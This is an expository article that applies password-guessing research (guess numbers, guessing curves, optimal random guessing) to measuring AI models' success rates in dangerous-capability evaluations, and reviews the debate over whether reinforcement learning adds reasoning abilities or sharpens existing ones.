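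To estimate how many passwords a model would guess before a particular target, password researchers sample n passwords from the model's probability distribution. A password with probability p appears np times on average, so they give each appearance a weight of 1/(np), which makes each password count once on average. They then add up the weights of the sampled passwords that are more probable than the target.

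In the six-password example, two passwords come before those with a probability of 0.1. If a sample of ten contains the first password four times and the second twice, the estimate is 4/(10 × 0.4) + 2/(10 × 0.2) = 2, which is correct. If they appear five times and once, the estimate is 1.75. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. In tests, a few hundred generated passwords were enough to get the right order of magnitude, and 100,000 brought the error down to about 1%. Estimates are less certain for extremely improbable passwords, since a single one in the sample can greatly increase the estimate.

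They used this to compare attacks of up to 2<sup>80</sup> guesses, or about 10<sup>24</sup>. Kelley and colleagues had needed a cluster of 64 computers for several days to cover about 2<sup>45</sup> guesses. The best method depended on the number of guesses allowed. The structure-based method was ahead at first but left about a third of the RockYou passwords unguessed, and models that predict each character from the previous two or three overtook it in longer attacks. A tester who picks the method that does best in a short test may therefore underestimate an attacker with more computing power.

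### Limits on the best possible attack

Even the lowest guess number over several methods does not account for methods that nobody has tried. Blocki and Liu (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, calculate upper and lower limits on the success of Bonneau's ideal attacker instead of fitting a particular distribution to the rare passwords.

Researchers get the simplest lower limit on an ideal attacker's success by randomly splitting a sample of passwords into two parts. They list the most common passwords in one part and count how many passwords in the other part appear on the list. Anyone who had the first part could guess from the same list, so the ideal attacker must do at least as well, apart from a small allowance for chance.

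Testing the list on the passwords it came from gives an upper limit instead, because the list fits its own sample too well. Suppose 2<sup>33</sup> users, more than the population of the world, all have random 56-bit passwords. A list of their passwords would crack all their accounts, but only about one in eight million new accounts. To get tighter limits for long attacks, Blocki and Liu use a computer to find the distributions in which the attacker does best and worst, among all those reasonably consistent with the sample.

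Their results show that cracking methods could be much better. On passwords from 000webhost, a web hosting company, no method they tested could crack more than 14% within about 8.4 million guesses per account, while the ideal attacker would crack at least 39%. They conclude that even the minimum guess number can seriously underestimate an attacker. This is consistent with Ur and colleagues' finding that the minimum was a good match for one team of professionals in 2015, since professionals may also fall far short of the ideal.

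Choosing which attacker to plan for is partly a matter of judgement. Blocki and Liu appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that designers should assume the enemy will learn everything about their system. They add that a decision based on the ideal attacker won't need revising whenever someone writes a better cracking program. But no real attacker knows the password distribution perfectly, so a defender who plans for the ideal one may be protecting against an attack that nobody can carry out yet.

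### The gap between online and offline guessing

A guessing curve shows what each number of guesses achieves, but a defender still has to estimate how many guesses to expect. In *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014) estimated that a password is probably safe from online attacks if it can survive 10<sup>6</sup> guesses, and from offline attacks if it can survive 10<sup>14</sup>, a hundred million times as many.

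The same three researchers argue in *Pushing on String* that extra strength between these thresholds is wasted. Every guessing attack is either online, and stops before the lower threshold, or offline, and reaches at least the upper one:

| Guesses the password survives | Online attack | Offline attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>4</sup> | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 10<sup>7</sup> | Fails | Succeeds |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | Fails | Succeeds |
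| 10<sup>15</sup> | Fails | Probably fails |

Replacing the second password with the third makes a user's password 100,000 times harder to guess, but any attack that would have broken the old one would also break the new one.

Strong passwords may also do little to protect a company network if too many other users have weak ones, because each stolen account helps an attacker get into others. *Pushing on String* suggests that an attacker effectively controls the network once he has about 10% of the accounts, and perhaps much sooner. By that standard, passwords that people choose themselves probably can't protect a network against an offline attack. The article reports that 48% of the Carnegie Mellon passwords were guessed within 10<sup>14</sup> attempts, despite strict password rules.

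Both thresholds are rough. The upper one assumes a thief who spends four months attacking a million accounts with 1,000 graphics processors, each making a billion guesses per second. That is only about 10<sup>13</sup> guesses per account, and a thief who concentrated on a few accounts could make far more against each. Ur and colleagues' machine, with six graphics cards, made about 10 billion guesses per second against a fast hash function, so it could make 10<sup>14</sup> guesses in less than three hours. Graphics processors have become faster since then, which raises the upper threshold for any site that still uses such a function.

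Defenders can move the thresholds too. A genuine user who has forgotten her password rarely tries more than about a dozen, so a site has little reason to allow hundreds of thousands of guesses at one account. The site can also use a deliberately slow hash function. If each guess takes 10,000 times as much computing, a thief who could have made 10<sup>14</sup> guesses will manage only 10<sup>10</sup>. This makes the gap between online and offline attacks much narrower, and a password that can survive 10<sup>12</sup> guesses will withstand the offline attack.

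## Applying guessing curves to AI models

Testers could measure an AI model's success with the same curves that researchers use for passwords. Each part of a password attack has a counterpart in an evaluation:

| Password guessing | Dangerous capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Account | Task |
| Guess | Attempt |
| Cracking method, with its word lists and rules | Model, with its agent software, prompts and settings |
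| Login page or stolen hash | Verifier |
| Guess cutoff | Limit on attempts |
| Password still unbroken at the cutoff | Task still unsolved when the budget runs out |

Guessing curves apply to AI models only by analogy. No published dangerous capability evaluation seems to use guess numbers, but some researchers have applied similar ideas to text that language models memorise in training. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes how to insert a random secret into a model's training data and rank all possible secrets by the probability the trained model assigns them. The secret's rank is its guess number for an attacker who works down this list. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) instead counts how many times a user has to query a model before a memorised passage is likely to appear. This is closer to a capability evaluation, because the user makes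 repeated random attempts and has no list.

### Attempts-to-α and bits of difficulty

Two password measures apply directly to AI models. The share of tasks solved within k attempts, which is pass@k averaged over the tasks, corresponds to the share of accounts an attacker can break into with at most k guesses per account. Attempts-to-α, the smallest number of attempts per task at which this share reaches α, corresponds to the α-work-factor. METR (2026) defines a similar measure for spending, the lowest expenditure at which a model reaches a chosen score, and notes that it is finite only if the model can reach that score. Attempts-to-α has the same limitation, so attempts-to-90% is infinite for a model that has no chance on a fifth of the tasks.

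For a single task with success probability p, the difficulty in bits is −log<sub>2</sub> p. A task that succeeds half of the time has a difficulty of 1 bit, and one that succeeds 2% of the time has a difficulty of 5.6 bits. Each extra bit doubles the average number of attempts needed for a success, which is 1/p. Bonneau points out that this quantity, called surprisal, is the correct measure for a single password, whereas entropy describes a whole distribution. Milletarì and Kundu stress that a success probability measures difficulty only for a particular agent and grader. The same task may have a difficulty of 6 bits for one model and 2 bits for another.

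Bits are convenient for tasks with several steps. If a failure at any step ends the attempt, the difficulties of the steps add up, so three steps with a 10% chance of success each make a task of about 10 bits. The penalties in the expert best-of-N method, 1 bit for a first choice and 2.6 bits for a second, add up in the same way.

A guess number is fixed, but the number of attempts a model needs is random. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for reaching a chance q of at least one success:

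k ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

For the 2% task, a 90% chance takes 114 attempts, more than twice the average of 50.

Researchers studying memorised text can calculate p without waiting for a success, by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens. Testers of capabilities usually can't do this, because a task may have many solutions and an agent's actions depend on what its tools return. They have to count successes, which limits the difficulty they can measure. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with n attempts, any success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. The researchers made at least 16,384 attempts per problem, continuing until they had ten successes or reached 32,768 attempts. Even with that budget, tasks much harder than 15 bits would look impossible.

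Most tests have far smaller budgets. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classes a task as practically impossible for a model after, for example, 128 failures in a row. By the rule of three, this puts the success rate below about 3/128, so the difficulty is at least 5.4 bits. For a safety decision, this result is better recorded as "more than 5.4 bits" than as "impossible". Doubling the number of failures raises this limit by only one bit.

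### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose that two models, C and D, attempt the same five tasks:

| Task | C: chance per attempt | C: bits | D: chance per attempt | D: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/32 | 5 |

Averaging pass@k over the tasks gives their capability curves:

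| Attempts per task | Solved by C | Solved by D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 12% |
| 4 | 56% | 37% |
| 9 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 64% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 85% | almost 100% |

A tester who stops after four attempts per task will conclude that model C is more capable than model D, and one who makes a hundred will conclude that D is more capable. To solve half of the tasks, C needs 3 attempts per task and D needs 7. To solve 90%, C needs 1,419 and D needs 33.

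METR observes that if the relative costs of reaching different performance levels were the same for all models, each new generation would shift the curve left by a constant factor. One number would then be enough to compare two models. It isn't enough for C and D, because D needs about twice as many attempts as C at one point on the curve and about a fortieth as many at another. C needs 411 attempts per task on average and D needs 14, but these averages don't help either, because C's two hardest tasks account for nearly all of its average, just as a few random strings did for the RockYou passwords.

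### Guessing with and without repeats

A password cracker works down a list and never tries the same guess twice on an account, but a model draws each attempt at random and may repeat a bad idea many times. Suppose one of ten files contains a flaw, and an agent picks a file at random in each attempt and always finds the flaw if it picks the right file. Ten independent attempts will find the flaw 65% of the time, whereas trying each file once is certain to find it. Even asking a model for randomness doesn't prevent repeats. *Vibe Password Generation*, by the security company Irregular, reports that leading models asked to invent passwords produced predictable patterns and sometimes repeated a password.

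The six-password example from the previous section shows how much repeats can cost. The probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and four of 0.1, and an attacker who works down the list needs 2.6 guesses on average. Now suppose that he can't remember his guesses, and draws each one independently, choosing password i with probability q<sub>i</sub>. If the user's password is number i, he needs 1/q<sub>i</sub> guesses on average. Averaged over all users, that is

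Σ p<sub>i</sub>/q<sub>i</sub>

If he samples from the password distribution itself, q<sub>i</sub> equals p<sub>i</sub> and every term is 1, so the average is 6, the number of possible passwords. He would do equally well by choosing among the six with equal probability. Knowing the distribution doesn't lower his average here, because the extra guesses he needs for users with rare passwords cancel out those he saves on users with common ones.

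He can do a little better by guessing rare passwords more often than people choose them. Since the q<sub>i</sub> add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ √p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> = (Σ √(p<sub>i</sub>/q<sub>i</sub>) · √q<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> ≤ Σ p<sub>i</sub>/q<sub>i</sub>

The two sides are equal when q<sub>i</sub> is proportional to √p<sub>i</sub>, so the lowest expected number of guesses with independent sampling is (Σ √p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, which is 5.5 here. To achieve this, he should guess the most common password 27% of the time instead of 40%, and each of the rarest 13.5% of the time instead of 10%.

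| Method | Average guesses | Success with 1 guess | Success within 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working down the list | 2.6 | 40% | 100% |
| Random order, no repeats | 3.5 | 17% | 100% |
| Sampling in proportion to √p | 5.5 | 20% | 97% |
| Sampling from the distribution itself | 6 | 24% | 95% |

In this example, avoiding repeats helps more than knowing which passwords are common.

Several researchers have studied guessing without a list, mainly to understand botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that can't easily coordinate their guesses. *On Renyi Entropies and Their Applications to Guessing Attacks in Cryptography* (Boztas, 2014) derives limits on the success of single and multiple attackers. *Why Botnets Work* (Salamatian, Huleihel and colleagues, 2018) gives the square-root rule in general form and applies it to the 10,000 most common passwords in a sample from an Adobe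 leak, where it cut the average number of guesses from 10,000 to about 6,600. *Universal Randomized Guessing with Application to Asynchronous Decentralized Brute-Force Attacks* (Merhav and Cohen, 2018) shows that the attacker doesn't need to know the distribution. One of its methods feeds random bits into a slightly modified decompression program, which produces simple strings more often than complicated ones.

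Both papers prove that, as passwords get longer, the number of guesses needed by good independent sampling grows at the same exponential rate as with an ordered list. Repeated guesses can still add many attempts. For a string of ten symbols, each drawn from the six-way distribution above, the best independent sampling takes about 25 million guesses on average. Under a bound quoted by Salamatian and colleagues, an ordered list could be up to 19 times as efficient, a large difference for anyone who pays for each attempt.

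*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to making this comparison for AI models. It compares repeated attempts at 128 MATH problems with a single list, used for every problem, of the 1,000 most common answers in the benchmark's training data. Llama-3-70B found the right answer to 97% of the problems in 1,000 attempts, while the list contained the right answer to 73%. Ten attempts by the model followed by 990 answers from the list reached 91%. The list did better than all of the much weaker Pythia models, partly because its 1,000 answers are all different, while 1,000 attempts by a model usually produce far fewer different answers.

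No such list exists for exploits or long written plans. Two long answers are rarely identical, but an agent can pursue the same hopeless approach in fifty differently worded attempts. An attacker can prevent some of this repetition by giving each attempt a different starting point or a summary of earlier failures. Pass@k measured on independent attempts may then understate what the attacker can achieve.

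### Temperature and the number of attempts

Raising the temperature flattens a distribution in much the same way as the square-root rule. Dividing the token scores by the temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, and the software then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 2 therefore makes the new probabilities proportional to the square roots of the original ones.

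The square-root rule doesn't imply that an attacker should set the temperature to 2, because the software applies temperature to each token separately and the rule applies to whole answers. Salamatian and colleagues note that the two procedures give the same result when the symbols in a string are independent, but each token a language model produces depends on the ones before it. A high temperature may also introduce an unsuitable token that breaks a long program. Finally, the rule assumes that the attacker flattens the true distribution, in which an answer with a 10% probability is right 10% of the time, but a model may put most of its probability on a wrong answer.

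The more general finding, that the best amount of flattening depends on the number of guesses, is a better guide. In the table above, sampling from the flatter distribution does worse than sampling from the original with one guess, but better with twenty. Salamatian and colleagues found the same pattern in the Adobe passwords, and it fits the Codex results, where the best temperature rose with the number of attempts. Testers can't predict the best temperature for a given model and task from the theory, so they have to measure it at several budgets.

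### What testers can borrow from password research

A score such as 60% is hard to interpret without knowing whether the testers stopped after ten attempts or a thousand. Testers should publish the whole curve, mark where it stops, and list the unsolved tasks with a lower limit on their difficulty. For a task that is still unsolved after 100 attempts, for example, that limit is 5.1 bits.

Ur and colleagues took the lowest guess number over several well-tuned methods. Testers can similarly take the best result over several combinations of prompts, tools and agent software. Suppose C and D were two set-ups of the same model. Taking the easier set-up for each task gives difficulties of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 5 bits. The model then needs 3 attempts per task to solve half of the tasks, as with C, and 32 to solve 90%, slightly fewer than with D. An attacker who doesn't know which set-up suits a task can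 alternate between them, which at most doubles the number of attempts.

This method can overestimate the success rate, a problem that doesn't arise with fixed guess numbers. Suppose a tester tries ten set-ups, each with a true success rate of 2%, and makes ten attempts with each. There is an 87% chance that at least one set-up succeeds at least once, which would give it an observed success rate of at least 10%, five times the true rate. To avoid this, the tester should pick the best set-up from one batch of attempts and measure its success rate on a new batch.

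Testers can also read failed trajectories and change the prompt or tools before the next batch of attempts, much as the professional password crackers wrote new rules partway through.

An attacker with many targets needs only the easiest ones, which is why Bonneau describes having many accounts to attack as an important resource. A criminal who wants to extort money may not care which company he breaks into. If he makes one attempt at each of the five tasks above, he has an 88% chance of at least one success with C and 48% with D, so he should prefer C. A spy who needs the fifth task in particular should prefer D, because spending all five attempts on that task gives him a 15% chance of success with D and 0.5% with C.

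The criminal's figures assume that successes on different targets are independent. If all the targets run the same software, a single flaw may give the criminal access to all of them, or every attack may fail for the same reason.

### Where the analogy fails

Attempts differ in cost much more than guesses by a single cracking program do. A curve that counts attempts also misses changes in price. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives the example of a model whose only improvement is that it is 100 times cheaper, so that a cyber attack that used to cost $100,000 now costs $1,000. The curve would not move at all, although many more people could afford the attack. (A failed attempt may also get an attacker caught, which no offline guess can do.)

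An agent's chance of success can rise during a run, because a failed exploit may return an error message that shows what to fix. A password cracker learns from a wrong guess only that the password is something else. A run with twenty resubmissions counts as one attempt on the curve, even though it may involve more trial and error than twenty short runs. A difficulty in bits therefore applies only to a stated token budget and resubmission limit, and changing either can move the whole curve.

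Partial progress doesn't help a password guesser, because a login page rejects a password even if only one character is wrong. But an intruder who gets halfway into a network may already be able to steal something, and may be able to continue from there. If the intruder can continue, the difficulty of the whole attack is no longer the sum of the difficulties of its steps.

Keeping progress makes the most difference when successes are rare. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give approximations for a task with m milestones, each with a small chance p of success per try, and an attacker with B tries in total. The attacker's chance of finishing is about Bp<sup>m</sup> if a failure erases all progress and (Bp)<sup>m</sup>/m! if it erases none. With four milestones, a 0.1% chance at each and 100 tries, these chances are about 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 240,000, a difference of 15 bits. If the attacker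 can save progress only at certain points, a stretch of ℓ milestones without a save takes roughly p<sup>−ℓ</sup> tries, so the longest such stretch largely determines the task's difficulty.

Finally, Bonneau's curve is based on the passwords of 69 million real users, whereas evaluators choose or write their tasks, often because the tasks are easy to score or because current models find them hard. Milletarì and Kundu show how much the mix of tasks matters with an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one kind of task and 80% on another. Its average is 35% if three quarters of the tasks are the harder kind and 65% if three quarters are the easier kind. More attempts make the average for the chosen tasks more precise, but they can't correct a mix that doesn't resemble the real targets. Attempts-to-50% is therefore useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but it doesn't estimate how many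 attempts it would take to break into half of all company networks.

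## Whether a rare success shows a capability

A capability curve shows how many attempts a model needs, but not why the successful attempt worked. If an agent breaks into a test machine once in 1,000 attempts, it may have a real but unreliable skill, or it may have got in by luck. Researchers often don't distinguish between the two. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on a training method, notes that recent work widely uses pass@k with a large k to measure the limits of a model's reasoning.

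The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. The model produced a correct solution in one of its k attempts.
2. Whatever a model produces, it is able to produce.

A model that solves a task even rarely is able to solve it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reason in much this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, counting a problem as within a model's potential if any of k attempts passes the check. They argue that scores based on single attempts can underestimate a model that would solve a hard problem with more tries.

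The first premise can be false even if the checker never makes a mistake, because many checkers test only the final answer. A model can reach the right number through an invalid proof and pass without having solved the problem.

The second premise has an absurd consequence. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could write any text that a language model could write, so the second premise implies that it can prove theorems and break into networks. The same problem arises with real models, because sampling software gives every token some chance unless it discards the least likely ones. Even a terrible model therefore has some chance of writing any given solution.

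Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would succeed eventually, but point out that their models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts. This is a good reply for long solutions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM's chance of writing a particular 50-token program is 1 in 10<sup>250</sup>. Even if 10<sup>100</sup> different programs would work, UNIFORM would need about 10<sup>150</sup> attempts to write one of them. A computer making a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>. Random typing therefore does not explain a working program of this length within 1,000 attempts, but a model that writes plausible programs could still succeed by luck, even if it cannot predict which of them will work.

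### Lucky hits and the meaning of ability

The philosopher Anthony Kenny rejected the second premise in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) recounts his example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. The player can't repeat the throw because he never had the ability to hit the bull. On this view, one success in 1,000 attempts shows only that success was possible.

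In Kenny's other example, someone can pick a card from a pack that is either red or black, but he can't pick a red one on request. Similarly, a model may be able to write an exploit that either works or doesn't, without being able to write a working one on request. But someone who can keep drawing cards and look at each one can get a red card whenever he likes. An attacker with a good verifier and enough attempts is in that position, so he may have an ability that the model lacks.

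Other philosophers distinguish a simple sense of "able", in which anyone who rolls a six was able to roll it, from a sense that requires control. Kikkert argues in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* that people who exercise an ability, unlike people who are lucky, control the outcome in the situation at hand and can also do the same thing in a variety of circumstances. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts under identical conditions has little control over the outcome, even if it succeeds at the same rate on many different machines.

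In Romy Jaster's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to make it. One success in 1,000 attempts is too few for most purposes, but it may be enough for finding a flaw that experts have missed for decades.

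*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defines a task as feasible for a model only if the model's probability of success reaches a threshold δ, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Tasks with a lower but not negligible probability form the frontier of what the model is learning. A task with a 0.1% success probability would usually fall on this frontier. The threshold makes explicit how likely success must be for a task to count as feasible, but researchers still have to choose it.

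### What happens when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. They count a model as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that it was aiming at that task, and they don't assume that models have intentions.

They suggest testing this by varying the question. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34 because it is adding, its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24, but not when "+" is replaced with "plus". A model that follows an instruction to output 57 whatever the question also gets the original sum right without adding, but it fails the first part of the test because its answer doesn't change.

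On this account, the meaning of one success in 1,000 attempts depends on what happened in the other 999. If the model refused 990 times and really tried ten times, its success rate when it tries is 10%, and a better prompt might get it to try every time. But ten tries are weak evidence, and Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on the few attempts that remain after exclusions. If the model really tried all 1,000 times, it lacks the ability under those conditions. It may still have the ability under others, so a tester has to try different prompts and tools before concluding that it doesn't.

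Harding and Sharadin treat sampling settings and simple agent software as conditions of the test, not as parts of the model, but they think complex software can turn a model into something new. By that reasoning, a program that makes 1,000 attempts, tests each one and returns any that works is a separate system from the model. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, the system succeeds 63% of the time. The system can therefore have an ability that the model lacks.

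Their test is harder to apply to rare successes than to addition. Two sampled exploits are almost never identical, so a tester has to compare success rates before and after the change instead of checking whether the output stays the same. This takes thousands of attempts when the rate is 0.1%.

These accounts suggest that "underlying capability" is the part of a model's success that comes from what it learnt in training about the kind of task being tested, rather than from the number of attempts, the verifier or luck. A model can have more or less of it. The evidence for it is a success rate that is well above what the same search would achieve without the model, and that remains so when irrelevant details of the task change.

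### Does training add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

The largest dispute about rare successes concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The training greatly improves single-attempt scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before.

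Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models included Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, the largest with 32 billion weights. Most of these comparisons started with a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. The programming and image comparisons started with models already trained to follow instructions.

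The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

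A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose that a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem, and that training raises this to 80% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest:

| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern on Minerva. Training increased both the number of problems the model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved. On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. They concluded that training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding fundamentally new ones.

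They also measured how probable the trained model's answers are under the base model, using 16 answers to each of two AIME problems. Per token, these answers were about as probable as those the base model tends to write itself. This is weak evidence that the base model would produce them in practice. If training makes every token of a 2,000-token answer 1% more probable, the whole answer becomes over 400 million times as probable. The base model could also succeed by writing an equivalent answer, but a per-token average doesn't measure how often it would do so.

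To see whether the base model was only guessing, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on school maths problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On 24 of 25 such problems, at least one right answer had sound reasoning. On AIME the figure was five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case. The results for trained models were similar, at 23 out of 25 and four out of six. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, which is further evidence against guessing because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests that way.

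Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts shown. Yue and colleagues infer that distillation can add new ways of reasoning.

#### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers with bad reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a further-trained version, using a smaller model to judge each piece of reasoning several times.

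The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before. The trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even after 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is especially useful because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. But there was little difference on two easier sets of problems, which the base model could already solve within a few tries, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

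Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for right answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to a right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time, and that 20% of attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.26, and sound attempts average 0.64 above it while unsound ones average 0.16 below. Training therefore favours sound reasoning. It would instead favour a flawed shortcut on a problem where the shortcut gives the right answer more often than a proper argument does.

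The judge is a weak point in the experiment. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and compared lenient and strict ways of combining them, but it could still grade base models more harshly because their answers are often badly formatted. If it rejected sound but untidy reasoning, the results would overstate the benefit of training. The results are also compatible with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, because a model can reach most of its right answers by bad reasoning and still find a sound solution once in a thousand attempts.

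#### Longer training and stricter measures

The earlier experiments may have stopped training too soon. Wen and colleagues describe two projects with more favourable results. ProRL, which trained for longer, found new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting lead on a programming benchmark. If training can produce such gains, the crossing curves in Yue and colleagues' experiments do not show a general limit on reinforcement learning.

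Dragoi and colleagues, in *Beyond Pass@k*, object to counting a problem as solved after a single success. They use Cover@τ, which requires a minimum success rate on each problem. On a set of probability problems that differed from the training problems, the base model scored far higher than the trained models when given many attempts. It kept this lead when the required success rate was below 1%, but its score dropped sharply when the requirement was 2.5%.

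The gap is also large at high thresholds. Averaged over five kinds of problem, the base model solved 1.1% of problems in at least 80% of attempts. After training with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the figure was 12.0%. These results show that training makes models more reliable, which Yue and colleagues don't deny, but not that a base model's 1% success rates are luck. A 1% chance may be enough for an attacker who can check his results.

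#### The dispute in 2026

By 2026, researchers were looking more closely at why rare solutions disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) focuses on problems that a base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. The second condition implies a success rate above about 0.2% per attempt.

GRPO typically compares a small group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, there is no better attempt to reinforce, so the model learns little from that problem. With a 1% success rate and groups of eight, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same weights and can make the rare solution even rarer, so training may lose that solution before reinforcing it.

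Zhou tested a remedy on Qwen2.5-7B. The frozen base model first makes eight attempts at each training problem. If all eight fail, the training software ignores the reward for that problem and penalises the model being trained for drifting from the base model. Otherwise, training proceeds normally. In three training runs, this improved both the single-attempt score and the score after many attempts, compared with ordinary GRPO. The result suggests that the losses Yue and colleagues found come partly from a fixable flaw in the training method. It doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning can create abilities, because the remedy preserves rare solutions but isn't designed to discover new ones.

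Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure the limits of a model's reasoning. AGPO uses pass@k with a large k, while *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a shift towards judging the reasoning separately from the answer. The evidence for each side comes mostly from small and medium-sized models, because reinforcement learning is expensive. It supports the claim that this training often sharpens existing abilities, but not that it can never add new ones.

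### How much guessing can explain

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses blindly has a 0.1% chance of being right on each try, and a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. The table shows how quickly guessing becomes useless as the number of possible answers grows:

| Possible answers | 1 guess | 128 guesses | 1,024 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
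| 30 | 3% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 12% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A year's AIME has 30 problems, so blind guessing would solve about 19 of them within 1,024 tries each. A model would have to solve at least 24 before a tester could rule out blind guessing at the usual 5% level. Pass@1,024 is therefore a poor test of whether a model can solve AIME problems.

The number of successes on each problem is much more informative. In 1,024 tries, blind guessing gets a particular problem right about once on average, and has only a 0.4% chance of getting it right five or more times. A model that gets it right 50 times is clearly not guessing blindly, although pass@1,024 scores it the same on that problem as a model that gets it right once.

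A model can also make informed guesses without solving the problem. It may have learnt that small numbers are common answers, or it may narrow down the possibilities. A list of common answers, like the one Yona and colleagues used, is therefore a stricter baseline than random numbers.

### Separating the model from the search

A tester can get another baseline from the model's own attempts by scoring its answers to each problem against the correct answer to a different problem. If a thousand answers to one problem include the right answer to another, the match is a coincidence, so the share of problems "solved" this way shows how often the model would succeed through its general guessing habits alone. This baseline doesn't account for guesses that use clues in the problem, such as a hint that the answer must be even.

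For tasks such as writing exploits, where no one can list the possible answers, a much weaker model can serve as the baseline. The tester gives both models the same tools, verifier and number of attempts. The weaker model should be able to use the tools, because otherwise its failure may show only that it can't format a command.

One success is not enough to show that a new model succeeds more often than a weaker one. Suppose the new model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the weaker model never succeeds in the same number. If both had the same success rate, a single success would be equally likely to come from either. If there were five successes, all five would come from the new model by chance only about 3% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, the new model would need about 5,000 attempts to succeed five times, and the weaker model would need to be given the same number.

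The tester also has to decide whether "the same budget" means the same number of attempts or the same spending. If the weaker model costs a hundredth as much per attempt, it can make a hundred times as many attempts for the same money, and might match the new model's results with much less underlying capability. Comparing the models at equal attempts is the better test of skill, while comparing them at equal spending shows whether the new model lets an attacker do anything he couldn't already do for the same money.

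Comparing the model with a search program that has no language model is a stricter test. Security researchers, for example, use fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. If a fuzzer finds the same crash with the same computing budget, the model's success is not evidence that it understands the code. Where no specialised program exists, the tester can keep the agent software and replace the model's decisions with random choices among valid commands. Any successes this random version achieves come from the software, the verifier or an easy task.

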